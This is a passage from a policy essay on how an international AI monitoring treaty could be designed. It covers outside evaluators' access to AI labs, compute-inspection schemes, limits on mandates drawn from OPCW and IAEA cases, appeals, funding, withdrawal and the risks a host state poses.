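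Until such methods mature, people will have to look at sensitive material. Labs' voluntary agreements with outside evaluators show what labs currently tolerate. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that evaluators often receive limited access, information and time. The EU's code of practice asks for "appropriate" access without saying what that means.

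Anthropic went furthest when it announced, in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), that it was giving a METR team access like that of its own employees so that METR could examine evidence the company would not publish. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the six evaluators have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessors. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models.

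Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, though it will generally try to share such details where they matter enough. The METR team also works apart from the rest of METR, and even METR colleagues with other Anthropic projects cannot see its work. A monitoring body could likewise assign a separate team to each lab, but then nobody could compare what the labs were doing.

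Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. It can require METR to remove information in narrow categories that the two agreed on beforehand, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, as Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access still need Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI announced narrower arrangements a month later. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Its rules for them include requirements on secure on-site workspace, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Assessors can see some of the material that OpenAI's researchers use, including source code, training data and checkpoints (saved versions of a model in training), according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with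 four firms*. Each assessor's access depends on its task. METR, for instance, will at first examine only OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

Apollo's terms are the most detailed made public. Its team of six will spend four months at OpenAI, which may withhold information for technical or security reasons or to protect intellectual property. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. According to the terms thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

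Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, criticised these limits in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She noted that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that Apollo may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to talk to other employees and that no standards yet exist for such work. Limits on conversations probably protect some trade secrets, but they make it harder for an employee to mention a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

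An inspectorate with treaty rights would have one advantage over these evaluators, because it would not need the lab's invitation. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, investigated the Hugging Face hack over three visits to OpenAI and got a more complete set of transcripts only on the third. They stood by their findings but, according to The Indian Express, admitted that fear of discouraging other developers from inviting evaluators had affected how they wrote and redacted the report.

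### A data-centre check with three audiences

A monitoring body could combine several of these protections by sending different information to different people. Suppose a treaty requires governments to declare any training run of more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Inspectors visit a Texas data centre with 100,000 chips, each of which can do up to 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. The operator says it has used the chips only to serve customers. In fact, it has used 5,000 of them for 70 days on a single training run.

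The chips keep sealed logs of when they worked together and how hard, but not of what they were computing. The inspectors choose 60 chips at random and read only their logs. If 5 per cent of the chips took part in the run, the inspectors have about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.95<sup>60</sup>) of finding at least one that did. They then follow its connections to the others.

At full speed, the 5,000 chips would have done about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 70 days. Chips never sustain full speed during a training run, so the analysts have to estimate what share of their capacity was used. If it was more than 33 per cent, the run exceeded the limit. From the logs, the analysts estimate between 30 and 40 per cent, or a total of 0.9 to 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

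| Recipient | What they see | What stays hidden from them |
|---|---|---|
| Two inspectors, on a sealed computer at the site | Chip logs, network records and power readings | Weights, training code and customers' data |
| Analysts in the secretariat | Number of chips, dates, and the estimated computing with its margin of error | The raw logs |
| Board | Whether the operator failed to declare a run above the limit | How the secretariat reached that answer |

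The raw data would stay at the site in a store with two locks, one controlled by the monitoring body and the other by the United States. Neither could secretly change the data, and both could re-examine it if someone challenged a finding. The treaty would have to specify what the board should conclude if the United States refused to open its lock.

This arrangement deals with the different kinds of leak fairly well. A dishonest inspector could learn how busy the data centre was, but could not take a model. The Chinese government would learn little beyond the result from its seat on the board. American intelligence could still try to tamper with the sealed computer, so China would need to examine it or a randomly chosen copy.

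### What the board loses, and how a cleared panel could help

A "yes" or "no" answer hides a difficult judgement. The analysts' middle estimate, 35 per cent of capacity, puts the run about 6 per cent above the limit, but their lowest estimate puts it below. Whoever in the secretariat sets the required level of confidence would in effect decide the case. Board members who see only the answer cannot tell whether the run was just over the limit or ten times the limit, though they would probably want to respond very differently to the two cases.

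Some members would know more than others. The United States could ask the operator, and China might have its own intelligence, but Kenya would have to trust the secretariat or follow whichever frontier state it found more persuasive.

Seeing the original evidence can also expose a false claim. In December 2002 American officials accused Iraq of trying to buy uranium from Niger. The IAEA asked for proof, received copies of the relevant documents in February 2003 and quickly established that they were forgeries. One letter carried the signature of a minister who had left office years before. A board that had received only the conclusion could not have discovered the forgery.

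The board could get some of this protection from a small panel of experts cleared to see the raw data. In the Texas case, the United States and China might each nominate one member, and the body could draw three more by lot from experts in other countries, with at least one from a state that has neither leading labs nor a chip industry. The five would work at the site without phones and could not take notes home. They would tell the board whether the logs are genuine and whether the secretariat's finding follows from them. They could also say whether the run was close to the limit or far above it, which would give the board most of what it needed without revealing the exact figure.

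If the American and Chinese experts both confirmed a breach, Washington would find it hard to dismiss the finding as a Chinese plot. A vote of four to one, with only the American dissenting, would be less conclusive but still useful. The panel would help least if its members followed their governments, and the Korean armistice of 1953 is a discouraging precedent. The UN side chose Sweden and Switzerland as neutral inspectors to supervise it, and the communist side chose Poland and Czechoslovakia. The two pairs often disagreed, and the inspections broke down within three years.

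The panel would also bring back some of the risk of leaks that the arrangement was meant to remove, because a Chinese expert who read the logs would learn how efficiently an American lab used its chips, which is a trade secret. Each government should therefore assume that its rival's expert will report everything they see, and the panel should see only what it needs to answer its two questions. If that would still reveal more than Washington will accept, China could nominate a citizen of a third country.

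The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a model for cases where the inspected state rejects the nominee anyway. A government that requests a challenge inspection may send an observer. The inspected state should normally accept the observer but can refuse, in which case the inspectors record the refusal in their final report. An AI treaty could require inspectors to record the rejection of a panellist in the same way, and let the board consider it when weighing the finding.

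## Limiting the mandate and the political use of findings

The board could use an accurate finding about the Texas data centre for purposes the treaty never mentions. If inspectors prove that the operator hid a training run, members might demand that the operator declare its next one, which is the point of the treaty. But they might also threaten to publicise the case unless the United States sold them more chips. The main legal protection against such misuse is the mandate, the part of the treaty that sets out the body's purpose and powers.

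A mandate written in vague terms is easy to interpret broadly. A board told to prevent "harmful uses of AI" could inspect almost any company. Members can also vote to give inspectors new tasks. Even without new tasks, inspectors can use their powers selectively, for example by visiting Chinese data centres every month and American ones once a year. Officials or board members can time or word a finding to suit one government, for instance by releasing it just before a trade negotiation.

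A monitoring body's mandate can grow without being abused. After the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors discovered that Iraq had hidden a bomb programme from them, and the agency looked for better ways to detect such programmes. Its existing agreements allowed some of these, such as taking environmental samples at places inspectors could visit, and the board endorsed those in 1995. Wider access required new legal powers, which the board put into a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, approved in 1997. The protocol binds only the states that accept it, so the agency became much stronger without imposing duties on any state that had not agreed to them.

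A new task is harder to judge when members disagree about whether the treaty already permits it, as they did at the OPCW in 2018.

### The OPCW's power to name attackers

Until June 2018, OPCW investigators in Syria could establish whether chemical weapons had been used, but not who had used them (UN News, 2018). A separate mechanism, which the OPCW ran with the UN, blamed the Syrian government for four attacks and Islamic State for two. But its mandate came from the Security Council, where Russia, Syria's ally, blocked an extension in November 2017. *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame* (Sanders-Zakre, 2018) reported that Russia then vetoed several attempts to restart such investigations. Ahmet Üzümcü, the OPCW's director-general, called the result a "major gap".

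Britain and its allies took the matter to the OPCW's plenary, where no member has a veto. On 27 June 2018 the members voted 82 to 24 to have the secretariat identify who was responsible for attacks in Syria that the joint mechanism had not reported on. The decision, *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018), also lets the director-general, at a member's request, help identify attackers on that member's territory.

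India, South Africa and the Philippines joined Russia, China, Iran and Syria in voting no, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018). Opponents proposed five amendments, none of which won more than 23 votes. The Stockholm research institute SIPRI counted 26 abstentions on the decision itself. If 18 of those states had voted no, the decision would have fallen short of a two-thirds majority. That November, Russia tried to curb the new powers and failed, The Moscow Times (2018) reported.

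The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Russia's Position on Entrusting the OPCW with Attributive Functions* (2018) argued that members could give the OPCW the task of attributing chemical attacks only by amending the Chemical Weapons Convention. It also said that naming a guilty state is part of taking coercive measures, which only the Security Council may do. Both routes would have given opponents a veto. Russia has one in the Security Council, and Syria could have blocked an amendment alone, because an amendment fails if a single member votes against it.

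Orakhelashvili (2020), a lawyer who had no vote in the decision, reaches a similar conclusion in *The Attribution Decision Adopted by the OPCW's Conference of States Parties*. He accepts that the treaty describes the organisation's tasks broadly and that the Security Council has no monopoly on establishing responsibility. But he argues that verification is about whether a state possesses chemical weapons, while naming an attacker is about a state's conduct in a war. The treaty gives the secretariat a modest, assisting role, and in his view the plenary gave it a "blank cheque". He also cites an opinion of the International Court of Justice (ICJ) that a properly conducted vote cannot validate a decision outside an organisation's powers.

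Supporters relied on other parts of the treaty, under which the plenary reviews compliance and may delegate functions to the secretariat. The rules for investigating alleged use also require inspectors to report any information that might help identify the origin of the weapons. This provision weakens Orakhelashvili's distinction, because the treaty's verification rules cover use as well as possession. Supporters probably have the better reading, though identifying where a weapon came from goes less far than naming the government that ordered the attack. Angela Kane, a former head of disarmament at the UN, thought the decision important but warned that a technical secretariat was moving into "a very political sphere" (VCDNP's *Angela Kane Interviewed about OPCW's New Attribution Right*).

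The team that took on the work limited its role to establishing facts. In its first report, it explained that members would judge whether Syria had broken the treaty and courts would judge individuals (OPCW, 2020). The report concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin twice and chlorine once at the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. Syria had refused to let the team visit. In 2024 the team attributed a mustard gas attack to Islamic State, so it did not blame only Syria's government.

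After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the new authorities opened the country to the investigators. With that access, they attributed a 2016 chlorine attack to Assad's air force (OPCW (2026)). They had reviewed more than 15,600 files and 53 witness statements. The new government had its own reasons to want its predecessor blamed, but the new finding makes it harder to dismiss the earlier ones as inventions of Syria's enemies.

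### Syria loses its vote and gets it back

Members used the first report to press Syria. In July 2020 the Executive Council gave it 90 days to declare its remaining chemical weapons, declare where it had made and stored the weapons used at Ltamenah, and resolve the gaps in its original declaration. In October the director-general reported that Syria had done none of this. On 21 April 2021 the plenary suspended Syria's rights to vote, to stand for the council and to hold office, but left all its duties in force (the OPCW's *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021)).

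OPCW members voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's voting rights, according to DW's *Syria stripped of voting rights by chemical weapons watchdog*. Arms Control Today's *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* reports that Britain's ambassador called the suspension "a measured response", while Syria's delegate warned that the OPCW was becoming a political tool. The disarmament blog The Trench found that opponents did not outnumber supporters in any region, which counts against the claim that the West simply imposed its will. But the suspension did not make Assad's government reveal its weapons.

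Under the 2021 decision, Syria was to regain its rights once the director-general reported that Syria had completed every measure. In November 2025 members replaced that test with a looser one in the OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), which let the council restore the rights "taking into account any progress made" and added that this set no precedent. Syria's state news agency reported that the council restored them by consensus in July 2026 (Eyon, *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support*, 2026). On the same day the council approved plans to destroy some of the weapons that Assad had hidden, according to the Associated Press's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026).

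Members had good reasons to reward a government that was opening secret sites. But they replaced a condition that an official could check with one that was open to their own interpretation, and the next suspended state will ask for the same treatment whatever the decision says about precedent. An AI treaty that lets the board suspend a member should specify whether partial compliance is enough to end the suspension.

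### The finding against Iran

The IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance with its nuclear inspection agreement on 12 June 2025, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions (UN Geneva (2025)). Iran had failed to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites, despite five earlier resolutions. The agency had concluded that three of the sites belonged to a secret programme that ended in the early 2000s, but it could not tell what had become of the material. In its resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA (2025)), the board put off deciding when to report the matter to the Security Council and endorsed talks between Iran and the United States.

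Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in later that month. The Iranian Foreign Ministry's *Message from the Foreign Ministry Spokesperson on X* (2025) accused Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director-general, of writing an "absolutely biased report". It said that Western governments had used the report to draft the resolution, which had then served as a "final pretext" for war. According to Ynet's *Iran publishes ‘sensitive’ Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion*, Iran also claimed to have obtained Israeli documents showing that its confidential letters to the agency had reached Israel. The first documents Iran published did not appear to contain concrete evidence, according to Israel Hayom's *Iranian media claims first leak from documents allegedly stolen from Israel* (2025), but Israel Hayom is an Israeli newspaper and not a neutral source.

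A few days into the war, Grossi told CNN that the agency had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon, Rudaw reported. Iran's foreign ministry treated this as a confession that came too late, but Grossi's report of 31 May had already said that the agency had no credible indications of an ongoing secret programme of the earlier kind. The board published that report but left the point out of its resolution. On 23 June, Grossi urged the board to keep using the agency "to work professionally and constructively" (IAEA (2025)).

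Iran kept inspectors away from the bombed sites. It later agreed on a process for resuming inspections there, then cancelled it when the board passed another resolution in November 2025, according to *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025). A second war began on 28 February 2026. In June the board voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, to demand a full account of Iran's enriched uranium (ExchangeMonitor, *IAEA Board of Governors passes resolution ordering Iran disclosure*, 2026). Iran meanwhile threatened legal action over the leak of another confidential report (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Iran Vows Legal Action over IAEA Confidential Report Leak*).

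On 9 September 2026, the board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026) gives the vote as 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions. China, Russia and Niger voted against, and China and Russia can veto any new sanctions. Iran's ambassador called the resolution a "political tool" and said that air strikes had made inspections impossible.

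Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant that month but had no access to other facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The agency therefore could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material, including about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. Iran insists inspections cannot resume until the United States lifts its military threat (JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026)).

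These events show that politics influenced the timing. The United States, Britain, France and Germany chose when to press for the report to the Security Council, and did so 15 months after the finding on which it rested. There is much less evidence that politics corrupted the facts. Iran has never explained the uranium in a way the agency considers credible, and nobody has shown that Grossi worked with Israel. The vote probably did not cause the attack, since an air campaign on that scale takes months to prepare, but it did make the attack easier to justify.

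Comparing cases is a better way to look for bias. In 2004 South Korea, an American ally, admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched about a fifth of a gram of uranium. The board expressed serious concern but did not find South Korea non-compliant. South Korea had disclosed the experiments itself and cooperated afterwards, so the lighter treatment is defensible. An AI board would need to keep public records of such cases so that outsiders could compare how it treated an American lab and a Chinese one.

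### What members might pursue in the name of safety

The word "safety" covers much more than chemical or nuclear weapons do, so an AI board would have more room to pursue other aims.

| Aim | How it could enter | Who would fear it most |
|---|---|---|
| Trade advantage | Members set a threshold, or time an inspection, to delay a competitor's model | American and Chinese labs, and smaller developers in countries such as France and South Korea |
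| Export control | A chip supplier uses inspectors' counts to decide which buyers to refuse | China, and large buyers such as India and the Gulf states |
| Censorship | The board adds "harmful information" to its list of dangers | The United States, journalists and civil-society groups |
| Military intelligence | Inspectors learn about data centres that also serve armed forces | The United States, China and their military partners |
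| Redistribution of technology | The board demands models or methods as the remedy for a breach | Frontier labs and their governments |

Some governments would consider these aims legitimate. Kenya might join mainly to gain access to AI, as many states accepted nuclear inspections in return for a promise of peaceful nuclear technology. It would also fear that richer countries might use safety as an excuse to deny it AI. The treaty could put access in a separate chapter with its own committee and budget, so that no government had to pursue it through an inspection report.

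Export control is harder to exclude because cutting off chips may be the strongest penalty available. The treaty could allow members to cut off a country's chips after the board finds it in breach, but forbid them to use inspectors' data for any other export decision. China would still suspect that American officials were reading the chip counts.

A ban on "harmful information" could cover instructions for making nerve gas as well as criticism of a president. Drafters could instead name specific AI abilities, such as giving substantial help to someone making a biological weapon. If the treaty exempts military data centres, a government can move a forbidden training run onto an army base. If it includes them, inspectors should check only how much computing took place.

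### Closed lists and numerical triggers

A narrow mandate might read: "Inspectors may check whether each member has declared every training run of more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and may collect only the information needed for that purpose." Under this wording, inspectors would clearly have no power to demand a lab's customer list or its rules on political speech. A mandate to "ensure that AI is safe and trustworthy" could allow them to demand both.

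A closed list of monitored activities protects members well, but a cheat can use it to choose activities that aren't monitored. The Chemical Weapons Convention addresses this by banning the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, while basing much of its routine inspection on lists of particular chemicals. Chlorine is on none of those lists because industry uses it widely, but using it as a weapon is still a violation. An AI treaty could likewise ban deliberate evasion in general terms, limit routine visits to listed activities, and leave suspicions about anything else to challenge inspections.

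A numerical trigger leaves the board less discretion than a phrase such as "highly capable model", but it is still open to manipulation. A lab could split a run of 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations into two equal parts, each below the limit, and start the second from the weights that the first produced. The treaty must therefore count all the computing used to make a model, including later training and the computing other models used to generate its training data. Each of these counting rules requires judgement, so whoever writes them has some of the discretion that the number was supposed to remove.

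### How much proof, and who draws the conclusion

The OPCW's investigators publish their standard of proof, which lawyers call "reasonable grounds". They name an attacker only when they have enough reliable information for "an ordinarily prudent person" to reasonably believe that the attacker was involved. The first report on Ltamenah notes that the International Criminal Court uses a similar test to issue an arrest warrant. Convicting someone requires much stronger proof, yet the finding on Ltamenah was one of the main reasons for suspending Syria's vote. The suspension is easier to defend because Syria had a chance to answer and lost no money or territory.

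In the Texas case, the limit of about 33 per cent of capacity fell inside the analysts' range of 30 to 40 per cent. If every figure in that range is equally likely, the probability of a breach is about 70 per cent. That meets a "more likely than not" standard but not a 90 per cent standard. A sensible treaty would use the lower standard for ordering another inspection and the higher one for penalties. It should set both before the first case, when members do not yet know whose lab will be involved.

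Separating technical findings from political judgements also helps. Inspectors would report how much computing the chips had done and how sure they were, and the board would decide whether the United States had broken the treaty. The IAEA already divides the work roughly this way, though Iran still blamed Grossi for the board's decision. An AI treaty could go further by requiring any resolution to repeat the secretariat's main conclusions, including those that favour the accused state. Under that rule, the resolution against Iran would have included the secretariat's statement about the lack of evidence for a current programme.

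Board members should also have to explain their votes in writing and cite the part of the mandate they rely on. The IAEA's board voted on Iran behind closed doors in September 2026, and reporters learned the result from anonymous diplomats. At the OPCW in 2018, however, 25 delegations explained their votes, and Orakhelashvili could use some of those statements to examine whether the decision was legal. Written dissents would give a losing government a way to object without leaving, and would let others check later whether it applied the same principles to its friends. Many governments would write empty statements, but a member that had accepted 70 per cent certainty in a case against China would find it awkward to demand 95 per cent in one against the United States.

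### Appeals and amendments

No court has ruled on whether the OPCW's 2018 decision was lawful. The organisation's plenary or council may ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion with the UN General Assembly's authorisation. But a majority that has just passed a decision has little reason to ask for one, and a member that lost the vote cannot ask on its own.

The court can be useful when members do ask for its opinion. In 1959 the organisation that is now the International Maritime Organization elected a safety committee without Liberia or Panama. The organisation's treaty reserved at least eight seats for the "largest ship-owning nations", and both countries had huge fleets, but European governments objected that foreigners owned most of the ships. In 1960 the court advised, by nine votes to five, that members had to fill those seats according to registered tonnage, and they replaced the committee.

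States can appeal directly to the ICJ against some decisions of the ICAO council. In June 2018 the council agreed to hear Qatar's complaint against neighbours that had closed their airspace to Qatari aircraft. The neighbours appealed, and the court took until July 2020 to confirm that the council could hear the case.

A monitoring body would need faster rulings, perhaps from a standing panel of judges with a deadline of 60 days. Inspections would continue during an appeal, so that it would not give anyone time to delete records, but penalties would wait for the ruling. The panel should decide whether the board stayed within its mandate and applied the right standard of proof, without repeating the technical analysis. Judges should stay in office until their successors arrive. The World Trade Organization's appeals body had no such rule, and it stopped hearing new cases in December 2019 because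 the United States had blocked appointments.

Appeals would protect weaker members more reliably than they would restrain frontier states. The United States rejected a 1986 ICJ judgment in favour of Nicaragua, and China rejected a 2016 arbitration ruling on the South China Sea. Both might still value a court as protection against a hostile majority on the board.

Strict amendment rules can lead states to bypass the amendment process. The OPCW's rule was so strict that supporters of naming attackers used an ordinary vote instead of trying to amend the treaty. An AI treaty could reduce this temptation by listing which changes count as amendments: new kinds of monitored activity, new penalties and new uses of inspectors' data. These could require a double majority, which is demanding but gives no single state a veto. Adding tasks closely related to existing ones could require a two-thirds vote,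 and any member could appeal if it believed the board had misclassified a change.

### Keeping a narrow mandate up to date

A mandate written around today's training methods could soon miss the most important models. Suppose developers must declare any model trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and better methods each year halve the computing needed for a given ability. A model that takes 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train now would take 1.25 × 10<sup>24</sup> in three years, an eighth of the limit, and its developer would not have to declare it. Supporters of a broad mandate can reasonably say that a body that must wait years for ratification before it can respond would not protect anyone.

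The usual solution is to let members change technical details without amending the treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, has a simpler procedure for changing its lists of chemicals. Members used it in November 2019 to add the Novichok family of nerve agents, one of which had poisoned people in Salisbury in March 2018. The change took effect in June 2020, which was quick for a treaty but would be slow for AI.

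The EU's AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations pose systemic risks, and it lets the European Commission change that threshold. The European Parliament or the member governments can block a change, normally within three months. The Commission's power to make changes lasts five years and renews automatically unless the Parliament or the governments object.

A monitoring body could give a technical committee similar power within fixed limits. The committee might adjust the threshold between a tenth of its original level and twice that level, following a published measure of training efficiency. If efficiency doubled every year, the committee would reach the lower limit in a little over three years, and the body's members would then have to set a new range. The committee could not add a new kind of activity to the list. For sudden discoveries, the director-general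 would need temporary emergency powers like those in the MIRI draft, which lapse after 30 days.

Interested parties would have reason to try to influence the measure itself. For example, a lab that wanted a higher threshold could keep its most efficient methods secret so that progress appeared slower than it was. The committee would therefore need evidence from inspections as well as published research.

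Expiry dates can make members more willing to try a new task, because governments that dislike it know they will get another vote. But they also make the task easier to end. When the joint UN–OPCW mechanism lapsed in November 2017, supporters of naming attackers had to win a new vote, while Russia only had to block one. The OPCW did not name another attacker until April 2020. An AI treaty should therefore put expiry dates only on tasks that members add later, perhaps three years after each vote. If the core inspections also needed renewal, a frontier state with something to hide could end them by refusing to renew them.

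## Money, withdrawal and rival organisations

A state that loses a vote in a monitoring body can still stop paying, leave, or set up a competing organisation. The country that hosts the headquarters can also refuse visas. These powers matter most when frontier states hold them, because the other members could not replace those states.

The United States has changed voting practice at the UN by withholding money. In 1985 Congress decided to cut the American share of the UN's regular budget from 25 to 20 per cent unless members received votes on the budget in proportion to what they paid. The General Assembly never adopted weighted votes, but in December 1986 it agreed that the committee reviewing the budget should seek consensus, which in practice let the United States block budget increases.

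The UN Charter takes away a member's vote in the General Assembly if its debts reach two years' dues, but the rule is hard to apply to a great power. In 1964 the Soviet Union reached that limit because it refused to pay for peacekeeping. The other members avoided formal votes for almost a whole session so they would not have to enforce the rule, and in 1965 the United States stopped insisting on it.

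A member can also change an organisation's rules by threatening to leave. In 2018 the first Trump administration threatened to quit the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail, over what postal services pay each other for deliveries. According to the American letter carriers' union NALC, the United States, China and a group of European countries then worked out new payment rules, the members adopted them at a special congress, and the United States stayed.

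A state that leaves also loses influence. The United States rejoined UNESCO, the UN's educational and scientific agency, in 2023, partly because American officials wanted a say in its work on AI ethics. The United States is due to leave again at the end of December 2026.

### How donors steer the World Health Organization

Each member of the World Health Organization (WHO) owes an assessed contribution, a compulsory payment based mainly on the size of its economy. Governments, foundations and companies can also make voluntary contributions, usually for specified purposes. Assessed contributions supplied about three quarters of the WHO's income in the early 1970s but less than a fifth in recent years. In 2020–21 donors tied about 88 per cent of their voluntary money to particular programmes or places, and gave the WHO full discretion over only about 4 per cent.

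In *WHO's Budgetary Allocations and Burden of Disease* (2008), David Stuckler and colleagues compared the WHO's regular budget, which member states control, with the money it received from donors. Infectious diseases took a much larger share of the donors' money than of the regular budget. The WHO assigned 87 per cent of its 2006–07 budget to infectious diseases and 12 per cent to non-communicable ones, such as cancer and heart disease. The division was similar in the Western Pacific, where non-communicable diseases caused about three quarters of deaths.

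Donors may have had good reasons for this preference, since infectious diseases cross borders and are often cheap to prevent. The comparison shows that donors changed the WHO's priorities, but not that the changes were bad for health. The Gates Foundation, for years one of the WHO's largest contributors, had this influence without a vote in the World Health Assembly.

Money tied to specific uses would do more damage in an inspectorate, because donors could decide which sites were inspected, even if the inspectors themselves were honest. For example, the United States could pay for ten extra inspections in China, or a Gulf state could fund work on biological risks but none on data centres.

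### What happened when the United States left

On 20 January 2025, President Trump ordered the United States to leave the WHO, and the departure took effect a year later. The country had provided roughly a sixth of the organisation's income. It left owing about $260 million in dues, although the law under which it joined in 1948 required it to pay what it owed for the current year before leaving.

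The WHO cut its planned budget for 2026–27 by about a fifth, to $4.2 billion, and expected to lose about a quarter of its staff by mid-2026. The remaining members agreed to raise their assessed contributions by 20 per cent, as part of an older plan to reduce dependence on donors. China promised $500 million over five years. In May 2025 members adopted a pandemic agreement that American officials had stopped negotiating. The withdrawal therefore weakened the WHO and gave its remaining members, including China, more say over its work.

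An AI monitoring body could replace American money more easily than access to American computing power. Without the United States, the WHO can still track diseases in more than 190 countries, but an AI inspectorate would lose access to about 75 per cent of the computing power in Epoch AI's data. If China also stayed out, the inspectorate would lose a further 15 per cent.

A treaty could make leaving slower and less useful. It could require two years' notice, with inspections continuing during that time. Any chips a state had bought as a member could also stay under inspection for as long as the state used them, as supplied nuclear equipment does under some older IAEA agreements. But if a government expelled the inspectors anyway, the body would depend on other countries to stop selling that government chips and machines. A cutoff would hurt most states badly, but the United States and China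 less.

### Paying for an AI inspectorate

Suppose an AI monitoring body costs $300 million a year. If its members used the UN's scale of contributions for 2025–27, the United States would pay 22 per cent and China 20 per cent, a total of $126 million. Losing both contributions would be serious, but the other members could still fund a smaller inspectorate.

Charging labs directly seems fairer, because they create the need for inspections and could easily afford them. The international funds that compensate victims of oil spills from tankers are a precedent. Companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year pay in proportion to the amount, but only governments vote on how to run the funds.

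A levy based on computing power would make the body more dependent on the frontier states. If Epoch AI's estimates of each country's share are right, $225 million of the $300 million budget would come from data centres in the United States and $45 million from those in China. Congress could remove three quarters of the budget by forbidding American companies to pay. The treaty could limit each country's companies to 25 per cent of the budget, as the oil funds temporarily limited the share paid from any one country. The levy would then raise $150 million, and governments would have to provide the other $150 million.

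The United States might also fight the levy from outside. In October 2025 members of the International Maritime Organization were about to adopt a charge on ships' greenhouse-gas emissions. The United States threatened supporters with tariffs, port fees and visa restrictions, and members voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year.

American drug regulation shows how an industry can gain influence over its regulator through lawful fees. Since 1992 drug companies have paid the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review their products, and in return the agency has accepted deadlines. Congress must renew the arrangement every five years, after the FDA negotiates its terms with industry. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. The FDA disputed some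 of the data. An AI treaty could reduce this risk by fixing the levy permanently, so that labs would have no regular opportunity to demand faster or gentler inspections in return for renewing it.

It also matters whether a lab pays its own inspectors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested this with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid the firms that audited them. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report a factory as compliant when it was not, and the factories reduced their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so the result does not show how much the central pool contributed,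 but an AI body could copy the whole arrangement.

A pooled fund can still run out if companies are free to stop contributing. They could instead pay three years' contributions in advance into an escrow account, and an independent trustee would release a fixed amount each month, whatever the inspectors found. Under the 25 per cent limit, American companies would deposit $225 million. If the United States left after that, the body would have three years to find other money, though it would still lose access to American data centres.

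| Source of money | How it could lead to capture | Possible protection |
|---|---|---|
| Assessed contributions | A large payer withholds its dues until it gets its way | A limit on any state's share, and a reserve |
| Tied voluntary contributions | A donor pays only for inspections of its rivals | Accept gifts only for training or general costs |
| Levy on labs | Labs seek concessions when the rate comes up for renewal, or a government forbids payment | A permanent rate and a limit on each country's companies |
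| Voluntary company pool | The largest labs threaten to stop giving | Several years' payment in escrow |
| Fees paid to a chosen inspector | The inspector tries to please the customer | Random assignment and a central pool |

Assessed contributions should probably pay for most inspections, and a limited levy for the rest. Governments already know how to collect dues, and a state that withholds them has to do so openly. Gifts could help poorer members train regulators, which matters a great deal to them but does not determine which data centres the inspectors visit.

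### What the host government can do

The United States' agreement with the UN requires it to admit people on UN business. It refused entry to the Palestinian leader in 1988 and again in 2025, when Mahmoud Abbas addressed the General Assembly by video instead. An AI inspector whose visa came late could not do the whole job by video, because some evidence would exist only on a sealed computer.

A host can also spy on an organisation more easily than other countries can. In 2013 Der Spiegel reported, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that American intelligence had broken into the UN's video-conferencing system in New York. An organisation in Shanghai would raise similar worries, since Chinese law requires citizens and organisations to assist intelligence work. Staff from the host country are particularly exposed to pressure from its government. China detained the president of Interpol,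 Meng Hongwei, when he visited in 2018, and later convicted him of bribery. Interpol, which is based in France, could not protect him, and protecting an official whose office and family were in China would be harder still.

A small country with no leading AI lab would be a safer host, as Austria is for the IAEA. The headquarters agreement could set a deadline of perhaps ten days for visas and let the plenary move the organisation if the host repeatedly refused visas. Offices in other regions would also help, and the IAEA already runs some of its inspections from Toronto and Tokyo.

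### The American position

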